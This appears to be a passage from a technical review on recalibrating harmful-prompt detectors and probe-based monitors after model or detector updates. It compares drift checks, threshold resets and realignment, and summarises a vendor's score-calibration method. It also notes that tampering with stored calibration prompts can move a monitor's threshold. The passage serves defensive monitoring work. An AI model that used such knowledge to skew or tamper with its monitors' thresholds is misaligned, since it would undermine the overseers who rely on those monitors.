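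Shire and Kim registered three predictions about this model for Phase 2, and all three held. They tested it on 63 cells, one for each combination of seven layers and nine updates. The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of the cells, compared with 73.0% when they used the mean alone. Many of the cells had barely changed, which makes them easy to predict. In the 22 that changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 17 and the mean alone was close in nine.

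The model calculates the false-positive rate for a set of prompts from the mean and spread of those same prompts, so it explains a change that has already happened. An operator can still use the idea as a check by measuring the mean and spread on stored calibration prompts.

### Checks after an update

Shire and Kim compared several checks that need no new labels, testing how well each identified the damaged cells among 156 from Phase 1. A cell is now one update on one dataset at one layer, and about two-thirds of the cells were damaged.

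The AUROC check re-scores the labelled prompts from before the update. It raises a flag if the AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or is now below 0.70. Both limits come from a benchmark by Duan. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the distributions of healthy scores before and after the update. The estimated-rate check computes the FPR from the mean and standard deviation of the stored healthy scores, assuming a normal distribution, and raises a flag if the estimate has at least doubled or halved. The direct count raises a flag if the number of stored healthy prompts that reach the threshold has at least doubled or halved.

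| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC before and after | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| FPR estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| FPR counted directly | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC check missed almost all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the harmless changes, because healthy scores can shift in the middle of their range without changing how many reach the threshold. These false alarms would matter more for an operator whose updates are mostly harmless. If one update in ten caused damage, about half of the estimated-rate check's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in five of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's flags.

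Shire and Kim had registered the prediction that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would pass fewer undamaged cells than the estimate. The percentages are descriptive and have no confidence intervals.

Even the direct count makes mistakes, because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% threshold before the update. With counts this small, the number afterwards could be 17 or 20 by chance. The estimate avoids much of that noise by using all 1,000 scores, but it assumes the scores are normally distributed. When Shire and Kim simulated equal shifts of many sizes, the estimate flagged 95% of the damaged cases but passed only 57% of the undamaged ones, which was worse than they had predicted.

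Comparing the two models' activations is also a poor substitute for measuring the FPR. The activations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had a similarity of at least 0.993 at every layer (1 means identical up to rotation and scaling), but the FPR still tripled between the two models.

### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, an operator runs healthy prompts through the updated model, scores them with the unchanged probe and picks a new threshold from those scores. The operator needs the prompts themselves, since their old scores don't measure the new model. In the nine Phase 1 cells, resetting on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% target. With fresh healthy prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. These results are descriptive too, and they use plug-in thresholds, so an operator who needs a guarantee still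 has to add the margin of a certified threshold.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, but the true-positive rate then depends on how well the old probe separates harmful from harmless prompts in the new model. Before the first Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79.1% at the old threshold but 35.1% at the new one, so the apparent gain in detection came entirely from the higher false-positive rate. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the reset. In the other cases, it stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

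Retraining the probe would have helped little in these experiments. The median AUROC of probes retrained on the updated models was within 0.01 of the old probes'. Other updates do more harm. Shire and Kim cite work by Bakker and Louizos in which fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by an average of 5 to 10 percentage points. An operator who sees a large drop in TPR after a reset therefore has reason to build a new score.

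*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), on detecting images altered to fool a classifier, requires fresh healthy data after any change to the classifier. If the operator refits the score, a separate portion of that data is needed to set the threshold. For a Mahalanobis detector, the operator recomputes μ and Σ by running the reference set through the new model, then sets the threshold on a calibration set run through the same model and scored with the new μ and Σ.

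Shire and Kim also tried realignment, which maps the new model's activations into the old model's activation space and keeps the old threshold. It preserved the AUROC, but with one of the two methods the FPR was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. Matching the threshold's rank in unlabelled live traffic worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5% after the update, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target and the detector missed most harmful prompts. Setting the threshold on stored healthy prompts avoids this problem as long as they still resemble current traffic. The operator also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change them can influence the new threshold.

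Most of the work in both the FPR checks and the reset is running the stored prompts through the new model, so it makes sense to do both after every update, before the breaker goes back into service. This takes more effort for a monitor that reads a model's replies or actions, because the updated model will behave differently on the same prompts, and someone has to confirm that the new behaviour is healthy before using it to set a threshold.

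### Keeping a whole range of thresholds comparable

A fixed threshold can also fail when the detector changes instead of the model it monitors. Cisco, which sells detectors of attacks on AI systems, retrains them often, and a threshold that used to flag one healthy request in 1,000 could flag one in 200 after a retraining. Choosing one new threshold is not enough if many customers have each chosen their own, since one may block requests automatically while another only logs the scores.

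*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes Cisco's solution. Each release converts its raw scores to a fixed scale where each value corresponds to a particular FPR. A calibrated score of 0.3 always means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1%, and 0.7 means 0.01%. Cisco refits the conversion for every release, so customers keep their thresholds.

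The fit uses only healthy data. It sorts n healthy scores from the new release and gives the k-th largest an estimated FPR of

(k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365)

This is approximately the median of the Beta distribution for that rank. The method interpolates between the observed scores, then maps the logarithm of each FPR onto the fixed scale. For example, a raw score that 0.03% of healthy requests reach becomes a calibrated score of about 0.60.

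Berlin tested the conversion on a public dataset of credit card transactions, with fraud as the anomaly. He fitted it on 59,706 healthy transactions and measured the FPR on 139,315 others.

| Calibrated score | Intended FPR | Realised FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The FPR in the last row is based on 13 false positives and has a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. It also conflicts with the paper's statement that 24 of the healthy transactions used for fitting share the highest score. If they do, the lowest nonzero FPR that any threshold could give on those transactions is 0.04%.

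The method needs a lot of healthy data for every release. By Berlin's approximation, estimating an FPR of 0.1% to within ±25% takes 64,000 healthy units. Beyond the largest healthy scores, the method extrapolates in a straight line from the last two points, but Berlin advises collecting more data instead of relying on that extrapolation.

Cisco still judges detection separately, by comparing the TPRs of candidate releases at the same FPR. A release can have the same FPR as the previous one at every point on the scale but catch fewer attacks. Berlin's test used only one version of one detector, so it shows that the conversion works on fresh data from the same source, but not yet that a threshold keeps the same FPR from one release to the next.
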